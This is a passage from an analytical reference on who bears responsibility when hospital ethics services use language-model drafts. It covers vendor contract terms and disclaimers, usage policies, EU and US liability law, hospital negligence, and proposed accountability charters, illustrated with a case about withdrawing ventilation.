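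A hypothetical consultant has ten cases a month and spends three hours on each. If a language model's drafts cut the eight routine cases to two hours each, the consultant saves eight hours and can spend seven hours instead of three on each of the two hard cases. In seven hours, the consultant could meet with a family twice and track down a missing relative. This could help patients in the hard cases more than any precaution against automation bias.

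There is some evidence for parts of the argument. Four of the trainees Dreher and colleagues interviewed said that AI sped up their decisions, and three thought that greater efficiency could leave more time for patients. Many of the trainees also formed their own view before consulting the model, which limits automation bias. The drone experiment shows that narrowing people's choices can improve their results when the system is right. But nobody timed the trainees or tracked how they used any time they saved, and no study appears to have shown that ethics services that draft with a model spend longer on hard cases.

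The consultant also has to keep the saved time. A manager who notices eight spare hours could fill them with four more routine cases. Lyu and colleagues' results also suggest that a consultant who reads model drafts on every routine case may bring the model's leanings to the hard ones.

The plan also requires someone to sort the cases correctly before anyone has studied them. Ethics services tend to recognise a hard case by the conflict around it, such as a daughter who objects or a nurse who refuses to take part. The ventilated patient had no known relatives, so nobody objected, and the consultant would almost certainly have classed the case as routine.

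## What vendors accept and what they disclaim

The model's draft contained nothing that would have made the consultant reconsider whether the ventilation case was routine. The company that trains a model largely determines how readily it asks questions, raises objections or gives a verdict. Yet the company's contracts leave nearly all responsibility for the advice with the people who meet the patient.

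### The vendor's influence on moral advice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a document it calls Claude's constitution and uses it in training. The January 2026 version describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. By default, Claude is meant to be even-handed on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ, as they do in many ethics consults. Companies that build products on Claude can adjust some defaults within limits Anthropic sets. An ethics product that a hospital buys may therefore have moral tendencies that come from two vendors, one that trained the model and one that wrote its standing instructions.

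In the constitution, Anthropic calls itself ultimately responsible for Claude and accepts full responsibility for its own actions, though it concedes that competition and commercial pressure affect them. It also expects companies that deploy Claude to take responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. These statements are not promises to a hospital, since Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* name several documents as part of the agreement and the constitution isn't one of them. In those terms, the customer also acknowledges that outputs may be inconsistent with Anthropic's views. This disclaimer is compatible with Anthropic's responsibility for Claude, because training influences a model's answers without fixing each one. But a hospital that received a bad moral argument from Claude probably could not enforce the constitution's statements about responsibility, and it has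 already agreed to the disclaimer.

Vendors can also change a model after a hospital has chosen it. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement lets the company update its services periodically. If an update materially reduces what the services can do, OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to give notice that it is leaving. A change in the model's moral leaning is unlikely to count as such a reduction. Suppose the old version recommended withdrawing treatment in 30% of a hospital's test cases and the new one does so in 45%. The services can still do everything they did before, so the vendor would have no obvious duty under that clause to mention the difference, even if it knew.

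### Who must review the advice, and who must hear about it

In October, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced clarifications to its rules for high-risk uses in areas such as health, effective 12 November. Under the *Usage Policy*, a qualified person with authority to change a high-risk recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. That person "remains responsible" for whether the result is accurate and appropriate. The person who receives the advice, or whom the decision concerns, must also learn that AI helped produce it. The policy lists stopping a treatment as a high-risk subject, so it covers a recommendation to withdraw ventilation.

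The requirements don't cover internal drafting, research or analysis "that is not the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered". If the committee adopts the model's draft almost unchanged, the draft is presumably the recommendation, and both duties apply. If the members rewrite it thoroughly, the model has arguably done only internal drafting, and the committee need not tell the family. Committees between these extremes would have to judge how much of the draft remained, and most would prefer to conclude that they needn't tell the family, because that avoids an awkward conversation.

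The disclosure rule also does not address the situation in the ventilation case, where the patient could not understand a disclosure and the hospital knew of no surrogate who could receive one. By the time the relative appears, the decision has been made, and only a broad reading of the rule would entitle the relative to an explanation of the model's part in it.

Deciding who is qualified is harder in ethics than in medicine. Anthropic's policy defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in its field, and a licence where the law requires one. Ethics consultants generally need no licence, and many committee members have no formal training in ethics. A committee could reasonably argue that its members are qualified together, but the policy requires an individual who is qualified. The requirements may not apply to research boards, because approving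 a study is not on the high-risk list and the policy excludes business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual. This omission seems strange, since a mistaken approval could expose hundreds of participants to harm.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid building or offering AI tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The earlier wording, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, banned providing such advice more generally and gave legal and medical advice as examples. Ethics advice itself needs no licence, so an ethics product could comply without involving a professional, unless its advice became medical or legal. A separate rule requires human review before anyone automates a high-stakes medical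 decision, but it doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, and the policies contain no general duty to tell the patient.

Hospitals can buy a version of ChatGPT called ChatGPT for Healthcare. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), its users must always verify its output and exercise independent professional judgement about a patient "without relying primarily or solely on the output". They may not use it to analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. The wording closely follows an exemption in American law that keeps some decision-support software outside medical device regulation, on the understanding that professionals can review the basis of a recommendation and do not primarily rely on it. The same terms also state that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Vendors have good regulatory reasons to include such clauses,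 but the clauses also help them in court, since OpenAI could reply that it had told the hospital not to rely mainly on the output if an ethics committee did so with a draft.

### What the vendor would pay

OpenEvidence, which supplies an AI reference tool for doctors, has much harsher terms than the two large laboratories. Its May 2025 terms of use (OpenEvidence, 2025) make the clinician solely responsible for evaluating the information and for using it in treatment decisions. The company disclaims liability for personal injury, "including death", and caps its total liability at $100.

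| | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | The service will match its documentation; otherwise "as is" | "As is", with no promise of accuracy | "As is", with no promise of accuracy |
| Most the vendor will normally pay a customer | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months | $100 |
| Outside claims the vendor will cover | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None stated |
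| Outside claims the customer must cover | Those related to breaches of the agreement, the customer's own applications, or its inputs and outputs | Those related to the customer's inputs or to breaches of specified policies and restrictions | Those resulting from any use of the service |

Suppose a hospital pays $3,000 a month for a model, and a court orders it to pay a family $1.5 million. If the hospital showed that the model was largely to blame, a cap of 12 months' fees would limit its recovery from the vendor to $36,000, or 2.4% of the award. The vendor might refuse to pay even that by calling the award an indirect loss, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms generally exclude. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's cap has no such exception, though it applies only as far as the law permits.

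The last two rows of the table matter more to a hospital than the cap. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the cost of somebody else's claim. Both laboratories promise to defend customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, subject to exceptions, but neither promises to defend a hospital against a family that says the advice was wrong. The hospital promises to defend the vendor against claims related to the hospital's own inputs, and the liability caps do not apply to that promise.

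In the ventilation case, the consultant's summary was an input. If the relative sued Anthropic over the recommendation, the company could argue that the claim related to the words "no known relatives" and ask the hospital to take over the defence and pay any judgment. The hospital would not have to do so to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own breach of the agreement or violation of the law. OpenAI's wording also covers outputs, so the hospital might have to take on a claim about the model's own reasoning too. American courts often require explicit wording before they let a company pass on the cost of its own negligence, so either argument might fail.

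A doctor can accept OpenEvidence's terms simply by using the service, so the party that promises to defend the company may be an individual clinician rather than a hospital with a legal department. This fits the pattern Elish describes, because the contract itself directs the cost of a failure to the person closest to it.

Products built on another company's model involve a further contract. The product company is the laboratory's customer, so it makes these promises to the laboratory and has a strong reason to ask the hospital for similar ones. The hospital, as the last business in the chain, can try to negotiate better terms, but the patient and the family never see the contract.

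For the same reason, the contract does not bind them. A cap on the vendor's liability to the hospital does not normally limit any liability to an injured patient who never agreed to the cap. The family's claim against a vendor therefore depends on general negligence and product liability law, which legislators have been changing.

### Laws that can reach the vendor

Europe has gone furthest in holding vendors liable. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were not negligent. It expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and AI developers as manufacturers. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Models already on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive, although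 a substantial update can count as a new product.

Several of its rules would help a family:

- A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.
- A court can order it to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that one is likely.
- A manufacturer owes the injured person no less because somebody else's conduct also contributed to the harm. The vendor could not reduce the family's compensation by pointing to the committee, though it might later seek a share from the hospital.

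The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. A breach of privacy or an act of discrimination does not qualify by itself. This makes some ethical mistakes easier to compensate than others. The directive covers a patient's death if bad advice leads a hospital to withdraw treatment, but it may not cover the wrong done to a patient kept on a ventilator for three months against her clearly stated wishes because of bad advice, unless she also suffers a recognised injury.

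A bigger obstacle is that the directive's recitals exclude information. They treat software as a product, but not the content of digital files, such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled similarly in 2021, in a case about the Austrian newspaper *Krone*. A health column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that inaccurate advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product.

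A language model falls between the two. A vendor would compare the model's draft with the newspaper column, since both harm people only if somebody believes them. A family would answer that a newspaper does not write a new column about each reader, and that the software malfunctioned when it wrote this draft. The family has the better argument when the model invents a fact or ignores an instruction. When the complaint is about how much weight the draft gave to one consideration, the output looks much more like a published opinion.

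The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence involving AI easier to prove. It would have allowed courts to presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system produced. That might have helped families with claims against hospitals as well as vendors, and with claims for harms outside the product liability rules. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It did so later that year, so those claims still depend on each country's own law.

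Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law addresses what Nissenbaum called the computer as a scapegoat, and it applies to hospitals as well as vendors. It still allows other defences, including arguments about causation and other people's fault. A vendor in an ethics case could argue that five people and a physician made the decision, so it would hardly need to claim that its model acted by itself.

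Section 6-1-1707 of Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between developers and deployers. This matters for hospitals, which would otherwise often be easier to sue than developers. It also matters because, as the mock verdicts showed, people who can no longer blame the machine do not reliably shift its share of the blame to the company behind it. But dividing fault is useful only once somebody has shown that the developer was at fault, which is difficult with ethics advice.

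### Why a claim over ethics advice is hard to win

A vendor would first argue that a professional stood between its product and the patient. Under the *learned intermediary doctrine*, which American courts have long applied to prescription drugs, a manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor, who knows both the drug and the patient and can weigh one against the other. A vendor could similarly argue that it warned the hospital to check the output, and that warning the patient was the hospital's job.

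The analogy has weaknesses. A drug label lists particular side effects and often their frequency, so a doctor can act on it. Anthropic's commercial terms warn that factual assertions may be false or incomplete and need independent checking. The warning does not mention moral judgements, and the committee could not have learned from it that the model treats a failed search for relatives as conclusive. A court might find the warning inadequate if the vendor knew or should have known of the model's tendency to do this. The doctrine is mainly a defence to claims about warnings, so it would not necessarily defeat a claim that the product was badly designed. It also assumes that the intermediary is learned. A prescribing doctor has studied pharmacology, while a lay member of an ethics committee may have studied neither ethics nor language models.

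Even without the doctrine, the relative has to show that the model's advice made a difference. A human decision does not automatically break the chain of causation, especially when the vendor could foresee it, and a vendor can easily foresee that people will follow a recommendation. But it is hard to prove what the committee would have done without the advice. Like many of Krügel and colleagues' participants, committee members could honestly say that the advice had not influenced them, and their testimony would help the vendor even if it was mistaken.

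The relative must then show that the advice was defective. Ethics advice has no error rate, so an expert witness could not compare the model with competing tools or with what the vendor advertised. The vendor could also find a respected ethicist to defend almost any answer within the ordinary range.

Some errors would be defects on any view. A draft might cite an invented court ruling, or wrongly tell a Texas committee that no second physician needs to agree when no relative is available. A product sold for ethics consults is also open to criticism if it omits the question of how thoroughly the hospital searched for a surrogate, because the question would be easy to add and a competent consultant would ask it. Claims about such errors concern facts, law or design, so a jury would not have to decide whether the model's moral view was correct.

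Under American law, vendors can also argue in their defence that the output is an idea rather than a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom collectors had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that product liability law did not apply to the ideas and expression in the book, and that the publisher had no duty to check its accuracy. But the judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. They suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be treated as a product.

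*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question about a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue. The judge declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, and allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may follow it but are not required to.

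CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports another lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI's chatbot broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment. In this case, as in Garcia's, the person allegedly harmed used the chatbot directly. A family complaining about an ethics recommendation would face an extra difficulty, because the patient never used the model and its output went only to a consultant whose job was to evaluate it.

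### The vendor's share in the ventilation case

Vendors have a fair argument for putting most of the responsibility on users. They don't know the patient, can't call the social worker, and can't tell whether "no known relatives" means that someone searched for a week or only glanced at the admission form. The same model serves users in Texas, Maryland and Montreal, where ethics committees have different powers. In Bloomberg Government's article, the lawyer Brenda Leong says more generally that people bear some responsibility for understanding that a chatbot is not their doctor or lawyer. If vendors had to guarantee every answer, they might refuse to help with hard cases, or charge so much that only the largest hospitals could pay.

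Users cannot inspect or repair the model. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to reverse engineer their services but make them responsible for evaluating the outputs. A hospital can still try the model on its past cases. OpenAI's policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" but allow model evaluation and benchmarking, so an ordinary trial would presumably be acceptable. However, even a careful trial shows only what the model does on the cases the hospital thought of. If the trial reveals a bad tendency, the hospital can add instructions or switch vendors, but it cannot retrain the model. The vendor can run thousands of test cases before release, and its customers share the cost.

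A sensible division of responsibility would follow these differences. The hospital should be responsible for what only it can find out, such as the patient's history, the local law and who looked for the family. The vendor should be responsible for the product's tendencies across many cases, for telling customers when an update changes them, and for any failure of the product to ask for facts its intended use plainly requires.

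Under that division, most of the fault in the original ventilation case stays with the hospital, because the error was in the consultant's summary. The relative's best claim against the vendor would be that a product for ethics consults should have included a question about the search. That is a claim about design, so it fits the distinction in *Garcia*. It would be much weaker if the consultant had used a general chatbot not sold for ethics consults.

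The hidden-leaning case is the reverse, because the error came from the model's training. The vendor was best placed to find the tendency that caused it, and bears more moral responsibility than anyone on the committee. Yet its legal position is stronger than in the original case. The relative would have to persuade a court that underweighting the chance of finding a relative is a product defect rather than a debatable opinion, and that the committee would have waited if the draft had been more balanced. An American lawyer would probably advise suing the physician and the hospital first. If the hospital lost, it could recover at most a year's fees from the vendor.

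## What the institution answers for

A lawyer who sues a hospital over an ethics recommendation can make two kinds of claim. One is that someone who works for the hospital was negligent and the hospital has to pay for it. The other is that the hospital itself was negligent, for instance because it bought a model without testing it.

### Paying for staff and paying for the hospital's own decisions

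*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In the original ventilation case, a relative who proved that the consultant had carelessly described the search could recover damages from the hospital if the consultant was an employee. The rule fits committees badly because many American physicians are independent contractors, community members are volunteers, and New York requires committees to include a member with no employment tie to the hospital. Where a statute protects members who act in good faith, the hospital may argue that it is protected too. The rule also doesn't cover the model's own errors. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, points out that AI systems are products designed and controlled by distant companies, not employees.

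*Direct liability*, which American courts often call corporate negligence, concerns the hospital's own conduct. The leading early case is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). An 18-year-old broke his leg playing college football, his cast was too tight, and surgeons eventually amputated part of the leg. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital because the jury could find that the hospital had too few trained nurses checking the leg or should have required a second doctor's opinion. The jury could also treat the hospital's bylaws, state regulations and national accreditation standards as evidence of what a careful hospital would do. States differ in how far they accept such claims.

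By analogy, a hospital that uses a model for ethics advice should choose it carefully, limit what staff use it for, give reviewers the time and authority to reject its drafts, and watch for failures. In the original case, the managers who allowed twenty minutes for each consult may have breached the duty to give reviewers enough time, whatever the consultant did wrong. In the hidden-leaning case, no employee was careless, so vicarious liability does not apply. The relative would have to argue that a careful hospital would have tested the model on old cases in which a search for relatives had failed before using it. This claim has one advantage over suing the vendor, which is that the relative would not have to prove that the model's moral view was a defect. The relative would still have to show that the hospital ran no such test and that one would have revealed the tendency.

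### Moving part of the burden away from the bedside

Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, wants English negligence law to require more of the people who design, approve and endorse medical AI. Under current law, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did and that opinion withstands logical scrutiny. Berz asks what this standard requires when diagnostic software is, on average, more accurate than doctors.

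Under this proposal, accuracy alone does not oblige doctors to follow the software. Doctors should have to justify departing from its output only if regulators have approved the tool, an authoritative body such as NICE (which issues guidance for the health service in England) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it produced that output. An individual doctor cannot check the training data or the statistics, so the people who built and approved the tool should have to justify them. The doctor remains responsible for judging whether the output fits the patient.

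This division makes sense for ethics committees too, because the hospital is better placed than their members to question the vendor and run tests. But Berz explicitly excludes generative models, and endorsement would work differently in ethics. NICE relies on evidence of clinical effectiveness, which ethics advice mostly lacks. Endorsement also makes a tool harder to overrule. Berz would expect a doctor who rejects an endorsed tool to have evidence, such as a known bias in its training data, and would not accept "mere unease". In ethics, a nurse's unease is often the reason for the consult. If a committee needed evidence against the model before it could disagree, it would have even more reason to approve the draft. A hospital that licenses a model for ethics advice should therefore state that the licence creates no presumption in favour of the model's recommendations.

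Berz also suggests that hospitals could settle disagreements between doctors and software in the same ways they settle disagreements between doctors, including ethics consultation. The consultation would be of little use if the ethics committee had asked a similar model.

### A charter agreed in advance

*Accountability for large language models in health care* (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026, Bulletin of the World Health Organization) contains the most detailed proposal for dividing these duties. It begins with a patient who follows a triage chatbot's advice and is harmed by a late diagnosis. The clinician, the hospital and the vendor each have a plausible defence, because the clinician did not write the advice, the hospital had approved the chatbot for something less risky, and the vendor disclaims clinical liability.

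Their remedy is *earned delegation*, under which a model may influence care only if three conditions are met together:

1. The evidence for it is proportionate to the clinical stakes and comes from the setting where staff will use it.
2. Reviewers have the time, authority and support to question, reject or override its output.
3. The vendor, the institution and the clinical service have settled beforehand who is responsible for each foreseeable failure.

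Strength on one condition does not make up for weakness on another. The first condition is hard to meet. Mourão and Juliasse cite a review that found 4,609 clinical studies of language models, of which 1,048 used real patient data and only 19 were prospective randomised trials. On the second, they cite an experiment in which models working alone identified the correct medical conditions 94.9% of the time, while members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of responses. Because the participants were lay people seeking advice, the result is weak evidence about trained reviewers, but it does show that a person using an accurate model can do worse than the model alone.

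A hospital would record how it meets the conditions in an *accountability charter* for each use of a model. The charter has eight elements:

- the intended use and any excluded uses
- the level of risk, with reasons
- the evidence collected before deployment, and a repeat of the tests after any change of model or version
- named accountable parties at the vendor, the institution and the clinical service
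- the design of human oversight, including when to escalate a case and how to tell whether the oversight is working
- an audit of results for different groups of patients
- an audit trail, incident reporting and a schedule of reviews
- the conditions for suspending or withdrawing the model

Mourão and Juliasse illustrate the charter with an invented example of a hospital's triage chatbot. A clinical safety officer at the vendor answers for the model's performance, a deputy medical director for approving its use, and the head of emergency services for overriding it when necessary. The chatbot first runs without affecting care while staff measure how often it underestimates urgency. If that rate is too high in two consecutive monthly reviews, or if a single serious case occurs, a named clinical lead must suspend the chatbot within one working day of confirming the breach. No hospital has tested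 the charter, and no patients or front-line staff from poorer countries helped to develop it.

The rate of underestimated cases gives the triage charter a clear trigger for suspension. An ethics committee has no such number, so its charter would have to rely on failures that people can recognise. The following adaptation is this reference's own and is untested.

| Failure | At the vendor | At the institution | In the ethics service |
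|---|---|---|---|
| The draft relies on a wrong legal premise, such as another state's rules on surrogates | The product manager states which jurisdictions the product covers and corrects reported errors | The general counsel keeps the current local rules in the product's library | The committee chair has a member check each legal statement before the vote |
| The draft omits a preference the patient had expressed | The product safety lead makes the product ask about directives, relatives and who searched for them | The chief medical officer gives consultants enough time and full access to the chart | The consultant reads the chart and speaks to people who know the patient |
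| The model changes and nobody notices | The account manager announces changes in advance | The IT director suspends the new version until the ethics service has tested it | The lead consultant reruns a fixed set of closed cases and reports any shift |
| A clinician asks a chatbot instead of the committee | Nobody, if the hospital has no contract with the chatbot's vendor | The compliance officer sets the rules and makes sure staff have an approved alternative | The ethicist on call answers quickly enough to be worth asking |

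The table gives job titles, but a real charter would also name a person and a deputy for each. The vendor's entries have little force unless the contract includes them, and vendors' standard terms mostly disclaim responsibility for the advice.

Most hospitals could run the test for a version change. Suppose a hospital keeps 40 closed cases, and the old version recommended withdrawing treatment in 12 of them and the new one in 18. If six cases switched towards withdrawal and none switched back, chance would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). If eight switched towards withdrawal and two switched back, the net change would be the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The consultant should run each case several times, since some models' answers vary between runs. If the test showed that the model's leaning had probably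 moved, the committee would have to decide whether the change was a problem.

A charter for the hidden-leaning case is harder to write because nobody had foreseen the model's tendency. But Berz explains that negligence law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about. Any hospital can foresee that its model might have a leaning it doesn't know about, and can name someone to look for one.

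### What professional bodies and accreditors ask for

American guidance broadly supports this kind of governance, but much of it is voluntary and some of it is vague. In August, the American College of Physicians' *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) announced a position paper recommending that AI support clinical decisions while preserving physicians' judgement. The position paper bases its advice on "relationality, self-governance, and competence", as quoted by the medical reference service epocrates. According to Psychiatric Times (2026), it also calls for local governance throughout a project's life, with duties that increase with clinical risk and patients helping to decide on oversight. The paper gives physicians guidance on their conduct, but a professional society cannot make hospitals fund any of its recommendations.

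The Joint Commission has more influence because it accredits hospitals, and its 1992 requirement led many of them to set up ethics committees. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, released in September 2025, recommends that a designated person lead the use of AI, that the hospital's board receive regular updates, and that hospitals identify who monitors their tools. Hospitals should agree on monitoring duties with the vendor when they negotiate the contract. They should also monitor a tool more often the closer it is to decisions about patients, so a tool that shapes a recommendation to withdraw ventilation needs some of the most frequent monitoring.

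Both this guidance and the certification that the Joint Commission launched in 2026 are voluntary. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the certification covers a hospital's governance and does not validate individual products. A certified hospital could therefore use an ethics product whose advice nobody had tested. After *Darling*, however, a plaintiff could offer even voluntary standards as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

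The Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) puts functions that affect patient safety or legally protected rights in its highest risk tier. Ethics advice fits that description, although its examples are tools such as sepsis prediction and radiology AI. Under the template, the hospital lists every approved tool in a register, and a tool in the top tier needs written approval from clinical, technical and compliance leaders as well as the final approving authority. Each user needs training and written authorisation. The chief medical officer can suspend a tool at once if it seems unsafe.

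KHI also advises supervisors to introduce high-risk tools only to staff who have shown they can do the task unaided. For an ethics committee, this would mean asking new members to analyse several cases without the model before reviewing its drafts. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities publishes core competencies for ethics consultation and sponsors a certification for consultants. Both would give a hospital some basis for deciding who is qualified to judge a draft.

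Under US regulations for federally supported research, only an IRB's chair or an experienced member designated by the chair may carry out an expedited review. A board therefore could not officially delegate such a review to a model, though the rule does not specify how much of the reviewer's reasoning may come from a model's draft. The regulations also require the board to have enough staff to support its work. In 2022 a federal advisory committee made recommendations on how boards should review human research that uses AI, not on how boards should use AI themselves.

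### Whether European law treats ethics advice as high-risk

The EU's AI Act turns several of these recommendations into legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override their output. Under Article 26, a hospital using one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private providers of public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using certain systems. Mourão and Juliasse object that these duties are generic, because none requires a hospital to decide who is responsible for each particular failure.

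A tool for ethics advice can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through product law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) require a system to meet two conditions. It must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, and software that informs treatment decisions usually needs an outside assessment.

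Whether a product counts as a medical device therefore depends largely on how the vendor describes it. A company that sells "treatment recommendations for complex cases" has probably made a medical device, while one that sells help with ethical reflection can argue that it has not, even though a hospital might use both products in the same way. A disclaimer in the terms may not decide the classification, because the European Commission also considers instructions, technical documents and sales materials when determining a product's intended purpose.

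A tool can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed uses closest to hospital ethics are emergency patient triage and decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for healthcare services. A recommendation about one patient's ventilator doesn't fit either very well. Using a model to rank patients for scarce ventilators in a pandemic might count as triage, and a hospital that used a general chatbot for this could take on the duties of a supplier. Approval of research studies is not on the list. Most tools for ethics advice are therefore probably not high-risk unless they are medical devices, though courts don't have to accept a vendor's view of its own product.

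The medical-device classification also brings fewer duties towards patients. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires a fundamental rights assessment, and notice to people that a high-risk system helped to decide about them, only for uses listed in Annex III. An ethics tool classed as a high-risk medical device would need competent people to oversee it, but the Act would not require the hospital to tell the family that it was used.

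None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Whatever the level of risk, hospitals must already take measures to develop their staff's understanding of AI. The July regulation weakened this duty, and hospitals need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For at least the next year, a European hospital's duties over ethics advice will come mainly from negligence law, data protection law and its own policies.

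### Chatbots the hospital never approved

All these rules depend on the hospital knowing which models its staff use. Suppose a doctor on a night shift is unsure whether to honour a confused patient's refusal of treatment. To avoid waking the ethicist, the doctor describes the case to a chatbot on a personal phone and follows its advice. The hospital has no contract with the vendor or record of the conversation, and does not know it took place.

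Under KHI's template, a paid personal subscription is no safer than a free chatbot, because the hospital obtained neither under a contract that protects patients' data. Staff may use personal accounts only for low-risk tasks that involve no patient information. The guide recommends looking for unapproved tools through network management, software inventories and audits, but warns that policy alone often fails to detect them. A hospital's network would not normally detect a chatbot on a phone using mobile data.

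A ban might not protect the hospital in court either. Employers can be vicariously liable when employees do their jobs in a forbidden way, and a hospital that knew about the practice and ignored it might also be directly liable. The hospital would do better to address the reason staff turn to chatbots, by giving them an approved tool and an ethicist they can reach at night. Consultants could also ask at the start of each consult whether anyone has already put the case to an AI. People will answer honestly only if they don't expect punishment, so the no-retaliation rule that KHI recommends for staff who report concerns should also cover staff who report their own AI use.

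Committee members can cause the same problem. A member might paste a case into a chatbot at home before the meeting, or an AI notetaker might record the discussion itself. KHI warns that notetakers pick up sensitive remarks that people would never type into a computer, and ethics committees hear many such remarks. For meetings that include outsiders, KHI suggests saying in the invitation whether anyone will use a notetaker.

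### Whether a small hospital can afford this

One person can hold several of the required roles, as long as the hospital records who does what and names a backup for critical functions. This partly answers an objection that a rural hospital with one part-time ethicist might reasonably raise, that charters, registers and approval committees are for large institutions. Writing the policy is the less demanding part of the work. KHI's time estimates for the core sections total 7.5 to 11 hours, excluding meetings, legal review and approvals.

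Mourão and Juliasse also offer a reduced version for hospitals with few resources. The hospital would start by stating what the model is for, what it is not for, how risky the use is and who is accountable. Later it would add an override procedure and one safety measure, then full logging and independent review when it could afford them. They recommend starting this way mainly because the first step helps to stop staff from using a tool beyond its approved purpose, which they call the most common failure. They have not calculated the cost of any step.

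Monitoring is harder for a small hospital, partly because of money but also because it has few consults. Suppose 5% of a product's drafts misstate local law. A hospital with 12 consults a year has only a 46% chance of receiving even one of those drafts in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), and its reviewers might not notice it. Ten such hospitals sharing their reports would together receive about six a year. Mourão and Juliasse recommend that regional or national bodies host a shared charter and audit service. On these figures, small hospitals seem to need one even if each could pay for its own.

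Small hospitals may also get worse advice. KHI warns that developers often train and test AI on data from large urban hospitals, so a model may, for example, treat a missed appointment as a patient's choice when the real reason was distance. A model for ethics advice could similarly describe a daughter as uninvolved because she has not visited her father for a month, when she lives 200 miles away and has no car. Somebody local is more likely to know this, which is a reason not to cut back on human review. If a hospital cannot give anyone time to check a model's drafts, an arrangement with an ethicist at a larger hospital would probably serve its patients better than a licence for the model.

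### Where the policy puts the blame

Institutional policies can also put blame on individuals. Under KHI's guide, clinicians "retain responsibility for every patient care decision, regardless of what AI suggests". Staff sign a form acknowledging the policy, and the hospital chooses how to discipline those who break it. After a bad recommendation, the hospital could use the consultant's signed form and training record as proof that the consultant knew the rules. *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang and Xu, 2026) argues that responsibility cannot rest on individual vigilance alone.

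Under the guide, the chief executive or the chair of the board should approve the policy, and staff must be able to override clinical alerts without penalty. The charter goes further by naming people at the vendor and in management before anything goes wrong, when nobody yet has a reason to shift blame.

A policy can name someone who lacks the power to prevent a failure. A head of ethics who is accountable for the quality of review, but whose hours are set by the finance director, is a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they have little control over. A better test of a policy is whether each named person controls whatever would prevent the failure. Hospitals have a legal reason to write policies that fail this test, because *Darling* let a jury treat a hospital's own rules as evidence against it. If a policy promises consultants three hours for each case and they get twenty minutes,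 a plaintiff can use the promise as evidence. A cautious lawyer might advise the hospital to leave out that promise and keep the sentence about clinicians' responsibility.

In the ventilation case, nobody could have searched properly for relatives in twenty minutes, even if a policy had made the consultant responsible for doing so. The hospital could easily name the manager who set that time limit as accountable for it, which would give the manager a reason to reconsider the limit.

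## What records must contain and what they reveal

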